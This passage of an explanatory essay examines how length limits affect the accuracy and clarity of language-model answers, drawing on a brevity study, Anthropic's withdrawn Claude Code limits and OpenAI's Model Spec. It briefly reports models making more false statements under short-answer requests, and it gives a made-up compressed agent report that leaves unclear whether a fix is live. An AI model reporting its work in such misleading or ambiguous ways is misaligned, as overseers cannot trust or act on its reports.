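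Hakim's choice of problems probably inflates the gain. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right with each of two prompts, but only five of its ten mistakes are the same. On the ten problems it missed with the first prompt, its accuracy rises from 0% to 50% with the second, though the second prompt is no better overall. Hakim chose problems on which large models had done unusually badly, so almost any change to the prompt could have raised their scores. A fairer comparison would include a prompt with different wording but no request for brevity.

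Hakim picked the four large models partly because they seemed especially prone to writing too much, and therefore calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound. Two of the four, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, were below the study's threshold of 70 billion for a large model. Software extracted the final answers from the replies, so some of the gain could come from short replies being easier to process.

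Even if the whole gain is real, it applies to less than 8% of the problems, so a rise of 26.3 points on those would raise accuracy on the full set by about two points. Hakim didn't test brevity on the other 1,370 problems, and a loss of 2.2 points there would cancel the gain.

Brevity didn't close the gap in reading comprehension. Hakim suggests that the models needed the extra text to connect information from different sentences in a passage. But the ten-word limit was also much tighter than the one in mathematics, and it left little room for reasoning.

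### The length limits in Claude Code

Anthropic had the opposite experience with Claude Code, its coding agent. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic added two length limits to the system prompt on April 16, 2026. The model was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a test, and to "keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail".

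Anthropic had tested the length limits for several weeks and found no drop in scores on the evaluations it ran. After users complained about Claude Code's quality, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the limits had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20.

The users' complaints are poor evidence about brevity, because Anthropic traced them to three separate changes: the length limits and two others. It reversed one of those two on April 7 and fixed the other on April 10, before the length limits took effect. The 3% drop is better evidence because it comes from a test of the limits themselves.

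A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose an evaluation has 500 coding tasks and the model normally solves 70% of them. Two independent runs would typically differ by about three percentage points by chance. With about 1,900 tasks, a real three-point drop would be twice the typical chance difference. One low score among many evaluations could also be a fluke, although the drop appeared in both models. Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or give its size.

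Anthropic reported one result for the 25-word limit on text between tool calls and the 100-word limit on final answers together, so the incident also doesn't show that short final answers caused the harm. The 25-word limit could make the work itself worse, because the model can use its notes between tool calls later in the task to see what it has found and what it planned to do next. The 100-word limit might only make the final answers less informative.

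Hakim's result and Anthropic's are compatible. Hakim selected problems because large models had done badly on them, and the answers were short. A coding agent, by contrast, has to carry information through a long series of actions. Neither study tested what happens when a model removes only padding.

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems. Text that nobody reads isn't padding if it helps the model give the user a better solution. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually roll out any change that might reduce quality.

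### When cutting text changes the answer

The user loses nothing when a request for brevity removes only a stock opening or closing summary. But the request can do harm when it removes reasoning steps that the model needs to reach the answer.

Writing out steps can make a model more or less accurate. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and any mistake spoils the final answer. It would then answer correctly 82% of the time with ten steps, but only 67% of the time with 20. If the model would get a hard question right half the time without writing out steps, ten steps help a lot, and ten unnecessary extra steps lose about half of that benefit. If it would get an easy question right 95% of the time without them, even ten steps make it less accurate. Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which makes writing more steps more worthwhile than in this example.

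A model writes its answer one token at a time, so an explanation that comes after the conclusion can't make the conclusion more accurate. In February 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to usually give the answer first. It made an exception for hard problems when a model had no hidden reasoning, because avoiding mistakes then mattered more than being direct.

That exception has become less important. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that newer models learn during reinforcement learning to work through hard problems before answering, so they no longer need to be told to. In August 2026, OpenAI removed outdated guidance written for models that predate hidden reasoning, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If a model reasons out of sight, a limit on the visible answer should reduce its accuracy less, though the user may still need to see some of the reasoning to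 check the answer.

A short answer can also leave a false premise uncorrected. Giskard, a company that tests AI models, found in 2025 that models made more false statements when asked for short answers. One likely reason is that correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. For example, someone might ask for just the year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. The reply "1921" gives the right year but seems to confirm that the prize was for relativity. An eight-word reply could also correct the mistake: "1921, but for the photoelectric effect, not relativity."

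Most corrections don't need much space. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gave the example of a user who assumes the Earth is flat. The recommended reply used 27 words to say that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere and to ask why the user had brought it up. The model explained why the horizon looks flat, and described evidence such as ships disappearing hull first, only after the user mentioned the horizon. A 30-word limit would have allowed the first correction, but a demand for a yes or no might not have.

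Asking for "a short answer, but tell me if my question contains a mistake" may therefore be safer than asking for a fixed number of words. The model still has to recognize the exception, though. Claude Code's limits included an exception for tasks that needed more detail, and one evaluation score fell anyway.

### Answers that are too compressed

A model can also shorten an answer by leaving out the words that connect its facts. Suppose a coding agent has fixed a fault on a website and reports to the site's manager:

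> Race in session cache; TTL cut to 30s, retries idempotent now, flag off in prod.

This has 15 words and no obvious padding, but the manager has to work out what most of it means. "Flag off in prod" is especially risky. It could mean that the fix isn't live yet or that the agent has switched off something that was causing trouble. A clearer report has 44 words:

> The site sometimes logged users out because two requests could update the session cache at the same time. I fixed that and made it safe to repeat a failed request. The fix will go live when the session-lock flag is enabled in production.

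At four words a second, the compressed report takes about four seconds to read and the clearer one takes about 11. The manager loses time if the compressed version takes more than seven extra seconds to understand, and loses much more if they misread it and leave the fix switched off. The clearer report also omits the 30-second setting, because the manager has no use for it. It's usually better to shorten an answer by leaving out facts the reader doesn't need than by reducing the remaining facts to fragments.

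A word limit can encourage this kind of compression because abbreviations, symbols and missing verbs lower the word count even when they make the text harder to understand. The compressed report isn't a minimal sufficient answer, since it isn't clear to its intended reader. An engineer who had been working on the same fault might find it clear, and would then have good reason to prefer it.

OpenAI's earlier guidance treated several kinds of short answer as failures. When a user of its voice product asked for a detailed explanation of the causes of the First World War, the guidance counted a brief list as a violation because it ignored the request for detail. But when another user asked what to consider for a birthday party, it counted a long spoken list as a violation. The recommended reply mentioned a few things, such as the venue and guest list, and asked whether the user wanted more. Listeners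 can't skim speech, so a long list takes them more time than it would on a screen.

### What OpenAI says it wants

The February 2025 Model Spec told models to give thorough answers without redundant text, do laborious tasks without complaint, and favour output the user could use immediately, such as a complete email or working code.

The Spec also told models not to repeat what they had already explained. In one example, a user asks how to build a program that displays formatted text, then asks for an example with one extra feature. The second answer should contain only the new code, because the first already covered how to install the software. Similarly, the Spec allowed only one apology in a given context.

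These rules were guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec. A user could override them implicitly, for example through the subject or tone of a conversation. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it wanted users to be able to change style this way, but that truthfulness and objectivity should change only at a user's explicit request.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The earlier advice on length was in the chapter on style. The revision kept stronger defaults such as objectivity. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds that guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override.

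OpenAI has continued to shorten answers by updating its models. In May 2026, it changed GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On the day it published the revised Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* shows that this update was for people using ChatGPT free, on the Go plan or without signing in. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers didn't change. Neither set of release notes gives figures for how much shorter the answers became.

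A model that adapts to people's preferences could pad its answers less or more, depending on how OpenAI measures those preferences. A user's direct request for shorter answers is more reliable evidence than a vote between two finished answers, because people often choose the longer one for reasons that have little to do with using it. If OpenAI relies mainly on such votes, the model could become wordier.
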